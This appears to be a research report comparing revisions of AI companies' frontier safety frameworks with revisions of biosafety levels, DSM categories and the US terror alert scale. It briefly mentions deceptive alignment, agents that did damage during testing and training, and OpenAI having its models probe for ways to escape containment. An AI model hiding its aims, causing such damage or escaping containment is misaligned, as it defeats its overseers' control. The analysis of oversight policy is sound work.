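OpenAI also defines its AI self-improvement thresholds against an earlier pace of work. Under its 2025 framework, a model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

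OpenAI's Critical threshold, a fivefold speedup, is much higher than Anthropic's doubling. If OpenAI's speedup were the 1.9 times that METR estimated for Anthropic, it would be close to Anthropic's threshold but far from OpenAI's Critical one. The comparison is loose because OpenAI measures the time between generations of models, while Anthropic measures the pace of improvement, for which METR used the slope of an index. OpenAI would also have to decide what counts as a generation, which may be no easier than choosing a baseline.

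OpenAI's requirement that the speedup last for several months protects against false alarms from a single good result, but the company could then confirm a speedup only months after it began. The description of a superhuman researcher is supposed to give earlier warning, though it brings back the problem of judging whether a model can do a person's job. Like Anthropic, OpenAI is trying to build what its threshold describes. The Indian Express quotes the company as "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

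## What companies have changed in their thresholds, and what has stayed

Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research three times between February and July 2026, while OpenAI has kept the same wording since April 2025. A company can also add or drop a danger, change the number of tiers, assess models at different times, ask for different safeguards, or change what it promises to do when the safeguards aren't ready. A sceptic would expect companies to drop the promises first, because keeping them can delay a product, and to keep the list of dangers longest, because listing a danger takes almost no effort.

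### Fifteen versions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published fifteen versions of their frameworks between them. Anthropic ends its policy with a changelog that usually gives reasons. Google DeepMind's web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, lists versions and dates, so outsiders have to compare the documents or rely on summaries to learn what changed. The table leaves out the separate documents that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote to satisfy the law.

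| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | First thresholds, safety levels and promise to pause |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI, beta | Four categories with four tiers each |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | Critical levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Adds AI research; demotes autonomous replication; loosens rules on testing; makes safeguards less detailed |
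| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Adds deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims; sets out release procedures for misuse risks |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Adds a level for weapons help to state programmes; splits AI research into two levels |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Drops persuasion; cuts four tiers to two; adds a clause about rivals |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Narrows the range of attackers its security must stop |
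| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Adds harmful manipulation; sharpens definitions; describes risk assessment in more detail |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Drops the promise to pause; separates company plans from industry recommendations; adds a roadmap and risk reports |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Rewords AI research; states that the company may still pause |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Adds a lower tier; merges misalignment with machine-learning research; raises a security standard |
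| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Rewords novel weapons; changes when it must analyse a single model |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Rewords AI research again; changes what risk reports cover and who sees them in full |

No later version of any of the three frameworks was known by the end of November 2026. The companies revise at very different speeds. Google DeepMind updates its framework at least once a year, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), and has published a new version roughly every seven to nine months. OpenAI has revised its framework once in three years. Anthropic took 13 months to make its first revision but published four versions in the four and a half months after February 2026.

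Twelve of the fifteen versions revise an earlier one. Sorted by what they touched, with most revisions counting in several rows, they come out like this:

| What changed | Revisions, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Wording of a threshold | 7 |
| Safeguards required | 7 |
| Dangers covered | 6 |
| When or how the company assesses a model | 6 |
| Number of tiers | 4 |
| What the company does if safeguards fall short | 2 |

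Another reader might classify an entry or two differently, but the bottom row would still have the fewest changes. Companies have changed their promises about falling short only twice, in OpenAI's revision of April 2025 and Anthropic's of February 2026.

### What gave way first

The sceptic's prediction is therefore wrong about the timing. Anthropic had added one danger to its list and demoted another, and Google DeepMind had added deceptive alignment, before any company had clearly softened a promise. OpenAI changed its list of dangers and its promises in the same document. Anthropic first changed its list 16 months before it gave up its commitment to pause.

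The prediction is more accurate about the direction of changes. Both changes to the promises weakened them. The other kinds of changes went in both directions. For example, Anthropic lowered a security standard in May 2025, and Google DeepMind raised one in April 2026.

Biological weapons are the most stable category, appearing in every version from all three companies. AI research has stayed on each company's list since the company added it.

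Autonomous replication is the strongest counterexample to the idea that categories last. ARC tested GPT-4 for it, and it was one of the two dangers in Anthropic's first policy, but it no longer has its own threshold at any of the three companies. In October 2024 Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint", which called for more testing and faster preparation but no longer raised protections automatically. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it now thought the ability, at the level first described, didn't need ASL-3 protections. OpenAI moved autonomy to its list of research areas in 2025. Google DeepMind (2024) had a critical level for autonomy, but AGORA's summary of the next version, Google DeepMind (2025), lists only misuse and deceptive alignment. Part of the original concern is now covered by misalignment,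 which has a threshold at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Anthropic and OpenAI have scaled back their coverage of radiological and nuclear weapons with less publicity. Anthropic's threshold covered these weapons when the company tested Claude Opus 4, but its current one covers only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic did not mention the change in its changelog or its announcement of version 3.0. OpenAI also moved radiological and nuclear weapons to its research list. Both companies can defend this because the hard part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the material, which no chatbot can supply. Still, Anthropic could have explained this change, as it did a change in who may read its reports.

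### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

In May 2025, Anthropic summarised its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced it with a three-column table listing the dangerous abilities, what Anthropic plans to do about each, and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

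In the row on novel biological weapons, the industry recommendation and Anthropic's own plan differ widely. The recommendation calls for a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require security at about Level 4 on RAND's five-step scale. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones to more uses of the model, work out the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting them. The company therefore promises much the same kind of protection for the more dangerous ability as for the less dangerous one. Anthropic gave up an obligation that would have applied later, but GovAI points out that it did not lower any protection already in place.

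In an appendix, Anthropic still commits to delaying its work in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It will then delay until it can do the same.

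The most likely situation falls between the two. Anthropic has no commitment to delay if a rival is close behind and its safeguards are weak or cannot be judged from outside. The commitments also apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for AI research. A model that could stand in for a world-leading weapons specialist but was mediocre at AI research would trigger neither commitment. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

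The roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic says it will openly grade itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments, and that it will try not to weaken goals just because it cannot meet them. The goals in February included unconventional security research, central records of AI development that an AI would search for problems, and a "regulatory ladder" of laws that become stricter as risks grow.

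Anthropic reached some goals quickly. By April it had launched its security research projects and finished a report on how keeping more user data could improve its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the original text of a third goal, which was to find more serious jailbreaks in-house than all the participants in its bug bounty had found. The company had "moderate confidence" that it would do so by January 2027. By its own account, it reached the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons filters between April and September. The goal is close to one of the measures the policy lists for the AI research threshold, which Anthropic declared met five weeks later.

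The roadmap has produced work that outsiders can identify and date. However, Anthropic sets the goals and judges for itself whether it has met them, and launching a project is easy compared with securing a model's weights against a determined government.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic compared the old policy's results with what it had hoped for in 2023. The policy had made teams build better safeguards, and other companies had adopted similar policies. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would be a public event that persuaded other companies and governments to act, but that had mostly not happened. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that it was high. This "zone of ambiguity", as Anthropic called it, left the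 company with little evidence of danger to show governments.

Anthropic had also assumed that governments would be ready to help by the time models reached the higher levels. It now judged that governments were moving slowly and that politics had turned towards competitiveness. Yet one company might not be able to achieve the protections Anthropic had in mind for those levels on its own. Anthropic cited RAND's view that Level 5 security, meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

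These points explain why the old plan was hard to carry out, but the argument for dropping the pause is about collective action. The risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

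Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes inside Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected some people to be upset at the loss of what he called "binding ourselves to the mast". He said Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep to similar ones, but he accepted that readers could easily have got a different impression. According to thezvi, Karnofsky thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

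Anthropic had warned in the second version of its policy, which thezvi quotes, that it "might lower" its own safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. thezvi complains that this was a provision for emergencies. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may be the first to cross a threshold without the safeguards it once thought necessary, unless it has a clear lead or its competitors have all shown that they are safe.

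The critics are right that Anthropic went further than that clause allowed. Anthropic did not claim that a rival had created the emergency, so it had to rely on its board's general right to amend the policy. It did have that right, but this doesn't answer the complaint that people had relied on its promises. Someone may have taken a job at Anthropic in 2024, for example, because the company had said it would stop if it had to. thezvi adds that breaking such promises makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other's word.

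Most of these critics don't want Anthropic to go back to the old policy. Oliver Habryka, whom thezvi quotes, called it "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic should never have published it, but he also thought the company should be held to account for breaking its word. He would like Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but not because of an old promise, since that would look like an attempt to hold others back after its own rules had forced it to stop. thezvi credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly rather than quietly amending the policy just before a launch.

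The argument continued into the autumn, when Nathan Calvin listed version 3.0 among the reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including very strict biology filters and a delay to its Mythos model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that these were substantial sacrifices but thinks circumstances forced some of them.

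In November 2026, nine months after it gave up its promise to pause, Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, a Reuters report, says the company postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January.

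The delay is evidence that a company may stop for safety even without a binding rule. But a rule would make such delays more predictable. Nobody outside the company could have known before November that this one was coming, and it will end when Amodei is satisfied, by a standard he hasn't published. Amodei (2026) also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he gives no threshold for reaching that conclusion.

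### OpenAI's revision and the missing rewrite

OpenAI loosened a promise in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic did, but its revision drew much less protest. The revision lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after another developer releases a model without protections, as long as OpenAI says so publicly, adds little risk and stays more protective than the rival. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025) quotes OpenAI as also promising to confirm rigorously beforehand that the risk landscape has changed.

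The conditions make sense when, for example, a rival releases a model that will explain to anyone how to grow a dangerous virus. Most attackers can then use that model instead, so relaxing OpenAI's filters adds little risk and makes its model less frustrating for biology students. The reasoning is weaker if the rival's model is a little worse than OpenAI's or hard to get, because the filters then still stop some attackers. OpenAI decides which case applies, and the company is not publicly known to have used the clause.

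OpenAI's provision is much the same as the one in Anthropic's second policy, including the public admission. Anthropic also promised to lobby for regulation, while OpenAI promised to stay ahead of the rival. Anthropic later went beyond this exception.

OpenAI tightened its framework in other respects. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently reducing a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on a discussion forum, found the new structure clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and welcomed its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it noted that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that they worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Another critique, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected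 to leaving society at large to deal with persuasion, arguing that society could hardly cope with a model at the old Critical tier.

The rewrite that Constantin reported in August 2026 does not seem to have appeared. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged Astra against the existing Preparedness Framework and linked to the April 2025 post that introduced it. On 28 September it was still "working on a framework" to codify its new practices. It described those practices at length in a post on 18 November, but no new framework was publicly known by the end of the month.

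OpenAI has thus changed its practice before its rules, the reverse of the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. This order may be better, since staff learn what works before anyone writes it down. In the meantime, outsiders can judge the company only against a document from April 2025, although it has since released several models at the highest tier.

### Learning, competition or an approaching model

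Companies usually say that they revise their frameworks because they have learned something. They may also be responding to rivals, or to a model of their own that is about to cross a threshold and trigger a rule they don't want to follow. If companies revise because they have learned something, the changes should go in both directions and come at no particular time. If they are responding to rivals, the rules should get looser and the stated reasons should include rivals. If they are responding to an approaching model, the rules should get looser shortly before they launch it or find that it has crossed the threshold.

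Learning from experience explains Anthropic's revision of October 2024 well. The company had run its own tests for a year and could say which requirements had got in the way. But it had also listed four lapses of its own, and it responded to three of them by changing the rule: it lengthened the interval between tests, clarified the wording on autonomy tasks and dropped the sixfold margin. It responded to the fourth, weak elicitation, mainly by improving its tracking. Each decision had a sensible reason. Nobody could measure the margin with any confidence, for example. But a company that changes its rules to fit its practice will look more compliant every year, even if its practice doesn't improve.

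Anthropic's May 2025 change best fits the explanation that companies revise their rules when a model is about to reach them, because Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before it first had to meet it. OpenAI's April 2025 revision is a less clear case. Three months later, OpenAI released its first model rated High in biology. The original framework would have allowed this only if OpenAI had judged that safeguards reduced the risk to medium. OpenAI probably would have made that judgment, and its objection to rerating models with safeguards in place was sound. The clause about rivals is openly about competition.

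The three explanations account for different parts of version 3.0. Anthropic moved to general arguments about safety because it had learned that thresholds are ambiguous and that lists of safeguards written years ahead are too rigid. Those lessons do not explain why it dropped the pause, since a company unsure whether its model is dangerous has, if anything, more reason to stop. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for that change. Semafor relays an executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

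However, competition was not new in February 2026, and the capabilities of Anthropic's own models better explain the timing of version 3.0. On 10 February, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. It published version 3.0 two weeks later. Anthropic openly acknowledged the connection, writing that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". This can be seen as foresight or as removing a barrier as the company approached it.

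Of the three explanations, only learning explains Google DeepMind's additions well. A company worried about rivals or its next launch would be unlikely to volunteer new dangers to test for. The law may be a fourth explanation. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in September 2025, two months after the EU's Code of Practice named it as a risk that signatories must assess, although the company cited its own research. In April 2026 it added a governance section, which the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls "thin", and for the first time updated the framework without a press release.

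### Risk reports and safety cases

Tiers help a company decide which safeguards a model needs, but they are a poor measure of the danger that remains once those safeguards are working. Risk reports are meant to describe that remaining danger. Anthropic traces them to a May 2025 report on its safeguards, which it found useful for its own understanding. For each danger, its staff now describe the risk that remains after safeguards, say whether the company has crossed the relevant threshold, and compare its protections with those it recommends to the industry. They must also explain why the benefits justify the risk. If their case relies on other companies' models being just as dangerous, they must also analyse those models and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public.

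Assessing risk separately from thresholds lets a company judge that risk is low even if a model has crossed a threshold, which the first policy did not allow for. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In 2023, crossing a threshold was supposed to determine what the company did next, but executives now weigh it with the other findings in a risk report.

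Anthropic has kept its categories of danger but loosened their connection to what it must do. The thresholds still determine what goes into the report, because the policy requires Anthropic to cover at least the dangers in its table of thresholds. The August 2026 report is arranged by threat, starting with misalignment, and part of its introduction covers the two thresholds Anthropic had reworded since the previous report. A danger outside the table, such as mass persuasion, gets a chapter only if someone decides to write one. The rules for outside review and for delay both depend on the AI research threshold.

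Safety cases, a kind of argument borrowed from industries such as aviation, are a further step away from tiers. Google DeepMind asks for one only when a model reaches a critical level. But *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should need one before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. They would not have to place the model in a tier first. The safety case would cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

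The proposal fits the failures of that summer, when agents did damage during testing and training, before most rules applied. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and from there to the public. It trains frontier models without a live internet connection. It also has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape containment or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI says the new requirements slow its releases and describes its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as part of the same effort.

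OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. An aircraft engineer can argue from known materials and a long record of failures, whereas someone arguing that a new model is safe to train has mainly the previous model as evidence. How far the argument can be trusted also depends on who is allowed to reject it. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, so the decisions stay inside the organisation.

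Safety cases don't replace the old categories either. OpenAI asks at each stage whether the protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access", so somebody still has to find out what the model can do. A case that a model can be trained safely in a sealed cluster does little to show whether the model could help a customer grow a virus. OpenAI still uses the biology tiers to assess that, and it used them to rate the models it released in November. The new documents deal with what a model might do by itself while the company is building it, which the tiers covered poorly.

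Anthropic's latest measure addresses the same danger as its AI research threshold, but without using a threshold. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. Because the wait applies to every new frontier model, nobody has to work out whether progress has doubled or which years to use as a baseline. The Straits Times notes that Amodei himself recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic says it may lengthen its wait over time.

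## How other fields revised entrenched categories

The oldest capability thresholds date from 2023, so nobody yet knows how hard they will be to change after decades of use. Laboratories, psychiatrists and governments have used numbered or named categories for much longer, and some have tried to get rid of them. Economists and political scientists explain why this is difficult with a theory they first developed by studying technologies such as the typewriter.

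### Path dependence

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how the printer Christopher Latham Sholes spent about six years rearranging his typewriter's keys so that its typebars would jam less often, arriving at a layout close to modern QWERTY. By the 1880s, rival machines had solved the jamming problem in other ways, and some used a keyboard whose main row held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. QWERTY had little hold on the market at the start of that decade, when there were perhaps 5,000 machines in the United States.

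Touch typing changed this when it appeared late in the 1880s, because people taught it on QWERTY machines from the start. Businesses wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most businesses had, so each new QWERTY machine or typist made QWERTY a better choice for the next buyer or student. It was also easier for manufacturers to rearrange keys than for typists to relearn them. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

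Political scientists call such a process path dependence. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) uses the term for processes in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because switching to a once plausible alternative keeps getting harder. Pierson illustrates this with an urn containing one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The chance of drawing red starts at one half, rises to two thirds after one red draw and reaches four fifths after three in a row. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, another draw changes the proportions by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The first few draws, which are largely luck, therefore have a large influence on the final mix.

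Pierson takes four causes of this from the economist Brian Arthur: high set-up costs, learning, the benefits of doing what others do, and expectations about what others will do. All four can apply to a category. A hospital pays once to build a diagnosis into its records system, and its staff learn to use it. The insurer's software is built around the same code, and medical students learn the code because they expect future employers to want it. Anyone who later proposes a better category must get the hospital, the insurer and the medical school to change at about the same time, or accept records that no longer match.

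Pierson thinks institutions are harder to change than products. A company with a better product can take customers from its rivals, but few people can set up a competing legislature. Institutions also persist because it is hard to tell which part of a complicated one is failing, politicians seldom plan far ahead, and the rules for changing them tend to favour the status quo.

Critics of the theory have challenged the keyboard example in particular. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001) describes how the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the accuracy and the relevance of David's story. In Pierson's summary, they argue that path dependence matters only when someone could have known better and done something about it, and that far-sighted investors make such cases rare. Pierson replies that nobody can patent an institution or raise venture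 capital to build one. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants suited their users' needs very well. David cautioned that one cannot tell from a single story how much of the world works this way.

The critics' point also applies to categories. People may keep an old category because it still works, so its age is not evidence that it is entrenched. Better evidence would be that the people who know the category best preferred an alternative and could not get others to adopt it.

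### Biosafety levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on laboratory biosafety levels, which the World Health Organization (WHO) had dropped from its manual less than three years earlier.

Biosafety uses two scales that run from 1 to 4. Risk groups classify germs by how dangerous they are, and biosafety levels classify laboratories by their precautions. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) traces the scale for germs to a 1969 proposal that US health agencies and WHO later accepted. WHO (2021) says its laboratory biosafety manual, first published in 1983, became a de facto global standard and a foundation for national policies.

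In the foreword to the fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, WHO calls it a misconception that a germ in risk group 3 always needs a level 3 laboratory, which many people had assumed because the numbers matched. It says the danger also depends on what people do with the germ and how competent they are. Growing a virus in quantity is much riskier than running a test that copies its genetic material without growing it. The best-known such test, the polymerase chain reaction, was invented in the year the manual was first published. By 2020 it had replaced much of the riskier work, but the laboratory levels were still in use.

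Kojima, Makison Booth and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety standards*, argued for change while WHO was revising the manual. They pointed out that laboratories had typically handled Ebola virus only in high-containment buildings, whatever the procedure, and that this might have led countries to build more of these buildings than they needed. Many poorer countries could not afford to run them without outside help, and paying for one could leave ordinary laboratories short of money. The levels also focused attention on ventilation and waste systems, although most recent infections had come from human factors such as poor training. Later figures are consistent with this: Garbuglia and colleagues cite a study of 309 laboratory incidents between 2000 and 2021, in which staff errors in following procedures accounted for 69.3%.

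WHO published the new edition in December 2020, after five years of work. Staff now start from the planned work instead of the number assigned to the germ. They estimate how likely an exposure is and how bad it would be, decide how much risk is acceptable, choose precautions and review them later. Most work only has to meet core requirements. Riskier work needs heightened control measures, and a small amount needs maximum containment.

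Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021) describes this as discarding both risk groups and biosafety levels, but WHO did not go quite that far. Its chapter on national rules lists risk groups as one of three common approaches to regulation and reprints the four definitions from the 2004 edition in a footnote. WHO also kept ordered categories. The three sets of precautions form a scale, and the example risk assessment rates work on another scale, from very low to very high.

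Outside WHO, the numbered biosafety levels remained in use. The sixth edition of the main US manual still has criteria for levels 1 to 4, as ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) shows. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which publishes the manual with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), has accepted much of WHO's reasoning. In the foreword to *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, CDC makes risk assessment of each protocol the core principle. It also stresses that the manual is only advice, but recognises that some people may use it as regulation.

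Specialists who want a more flexible approach still tend to describe it using biosafety levels. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* offers a way to judge a procedure separately from the germ, but still assigns a biosafety level. *Laboratory-acquired Scrub Typhus and Murine Typhus Infections* argues for reconsidering the blanket level 3 rule for the bacteria that cause these diseases, but gives level 3 laboratories as its example of WHO's "heightened control measures." In their 2026 history of the manual, Garbuglia and colleagues describe the fourth edition's additions on security and on research that gives germs new properties, but don't mention that it removed the levels.

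This is roughly what path dependence predicts. WHO controlled the manual, but governments controlled the regulations based on it, and universities and hospitals owned the laboratories. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a count of 3,515 level 3 laboratories in 149 countries. WHO could easily drop the number from its manual, but a country that did the same would have to rewrite its rules and decide what each of its level 3 laboratories may now do. If ten national authorities each independently had a 90% chance of following WHO's change, the chance that all ten would follow is only about 35%, and a laboratory that works with partners abroad has reason to keep the old number until all of their authorities have changed.

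WHO published seven companion volumes explaining how to use the alternative, but it is harder to apply than fixed levels. An architect can design a level 3 laboratory from a list of requirements, while a risk assessment needs trained people and may produce different results in two similar places. WHO accepts such differences as a response to local conditions, but someone drafting a law or a building contract may not.

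Revision followed no fixed timetable. WHO published editions of its manual in 1983, 1993, 2004 and 2020. The fifth edition of the US manual appeared in 2009, and work on the sixth began in mid-2015. In slides titled *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, Potts describes the process as revision "as needed with no ongoing review".

NIH has begun to replace its guidelines on research with recombinant DNA, which were nearly 50 years old when NIH (2025) announced the effort. It released a draft on 19 August 2026 and took comments for two months, according to CITI Program (2026). Under the current guidelines, whether some accidents must be reported immediately depends on the laboratory's biosafety level. Under the draft, institutions would report incidents based on what happened, such as a possible infection or a release that could endanger the community,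 according to NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026).

### Personality disorders in DSM-5

The American Psychiatric Association owns the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) and can change any category in it by a vote of its trustees. But a change to one category can affect people who have never seen the manual, because American insurers use its diagnoses to decide what to pay for, courts hear evidence based on them, and researchers use them to choose patients for studies.

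The fourth edition of the DSM, psychiatry's diagnostic manual, was published in 1994 and had ten personality disorders, each with a checklist. A diagnosis of borderline personality disorder required at least five of nine listed features. Patients could meet that threshold with 256 different combinations of features, and two patients with the diagnosis might share only one feature. Many patients also met the criteria for several disorders at once. For these reasons, many researchers preferred dimensions, which describe how much of a trait someone has, similar to blood pressure readings.

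When the association began to prepare the fifth edition, DSM-5, personality disorders looked like the best candidate for such a change. The working group's first public proposal, in February 2010, kept five of the ten disorders, each described in a written portrait. Clinicians would judge how closely a patient resembled each portrait and also rate a long list of traits. After criticism, the group dropped the portraits and restored a sixth disorder. The final version was a hybrid of categories and dimensions. Clinicians first judged how badly the patient's sense of self and relationships were impaired, then rated 25 traits in five broad areas. They could still diagnose one of the six disorders if the pattern fitted.

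Two members of the group, Roel Verheul and John Livesley, resigned in 2012, complaining that the proposal was needlessly complex and poorly supported by evidence. Livesley had long argued for dimensions himself, so this was partly a dispute among reformers. The task force in charge of the new edition backed the proposal, but on 1 December 2012 the trustees kept the ten old disorders in the main part of the manual and put the new model in Section III, which holds measures and models that need further study.

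Zachar, Krueger and Kendler (2016), in *Personality disorder in DSM-5: an oral history*, blame disagreements within the working group and between the group and the committees that reviewed its work. Krueger had helped write the proposal, and Kendler had chaired the scientific review committee.

A scheduled revision did not help the reformers much. The association had planned the new edition for years and set a publication date of May 2013. A deadline makes people prepare alternatives, but anything still in dispute when it arrives stays unchanged. Inclusion in Section III made the defeat less complete, because clinicians and researchers could use the new model and test it against the old one. The group had already produced a 220-item questionnaire for measuring the traits. When the association revised the text in 2022, it left both models where they were.

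WHO considered much the same evidence when revising its own manual, the *International Classification of Diseases*, and made the opposite decision. The eleventh edition, which member states adopted in 2019, replaced the separate personality disorders with one diagnosis. Clinicians rate it as mild, moderate or severe and can add descriptions of the patient's traits. But WHO kept borderline personality disorder as an optional "borderline pattern" after specialists warned that patients might lose access to treatments designed for it.

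Governments and health services also depend heavily on WHO's classification, so dependence alone cannot explain why the American association kept its categories. The simplicity of WHO's model probably helped WHO replace its own. In an ordinary appointment, a family doctor can judge whether a problem is mild or severe, but rating 25 traits takes longer. WHO also compromised on the old category that had the most treatments.

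### The colour-coded terrorism alert

On 12 March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism by presidential directive: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The new Department of Homeland Security ran it from 2003.

The national US terrorism alert level was only ever yellow or orange. It started at yellow, rose to orange five times by the end of 2003 and returned to yellow each time. The government used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. It never used green or blue. An official who lowered the level to green would have been telling the public that the risk was low, and would have had to answer for that after an attack. Leaving the level at yellow carried no comparable penalty. The level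 for air travel rose to orange in August 2006 and stayed there until the scale ended in 2011.

Federal agencies had to prepare protective measures for each colour, and the government encouraged states and cities to do the same. The US Conference of Mayors estimated in 2003 that cities were spending about $70 million a week on extra security during an orange alert. Small-town police chiefs learned from these alerts that the danger had gone up, but often not what the danger was or whether it affected their towns.

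In 2007 Congress prohibited the department from relying on colours alone and required its warnings to include advice on what people should do. The law still required the department to warn the public, but did not specify the five colours. Two years later Janet Napolitano, the new secretary of homeland security, gave a task force 60 days to review the scale. Its members disagreed about whether to keep the colours, but thought three levels would be enough if the colours stayed.

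Napolitano abolished the scale in April 2011. Its replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, had two kinds of alert, one for a credible threat and one for a threat that was also specific and imminent. Each alert was supposed to describe the threat as fully as possible and to expire on a set date unless the department extended it. When no alert was in force, there was no level to announce. Officials now had to give a reason for keeping a warning in place, whereas under the colour system they had needed a reason to lower the level.

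Under the new system, the department issued no alerts in more than four years, because few threats were definite enough to qualify. In December 2015 it added a bulletin for describing general threats, which in effect restored a lower level of warning.

The revision was unscheduled. It happened because a new administration inherited a scale that comedians mocked and that its users had little reason to defend. Agencies had to rewrite their plans, but nobody's medical treatment, professional licence or building depended on the scale's colour ratings.

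### Why the outcomes differed

| | Biosafety levels | Personality disorders in DSM-5 | Colour-coded alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could change it | WHO for its manual; governments for their rules | One professional association | One government department |
| What depended on it | Buildings, regulations, training | Insurance, courts, research, treatment | Security plans and police overtime |
| Was an alternative ready? | Yes, but it needs trained assessors | Yes, but its designers disagreed | Only in outline before the 2009 review |
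| Was revision scheduled? | No fixed dates | Yes | No |
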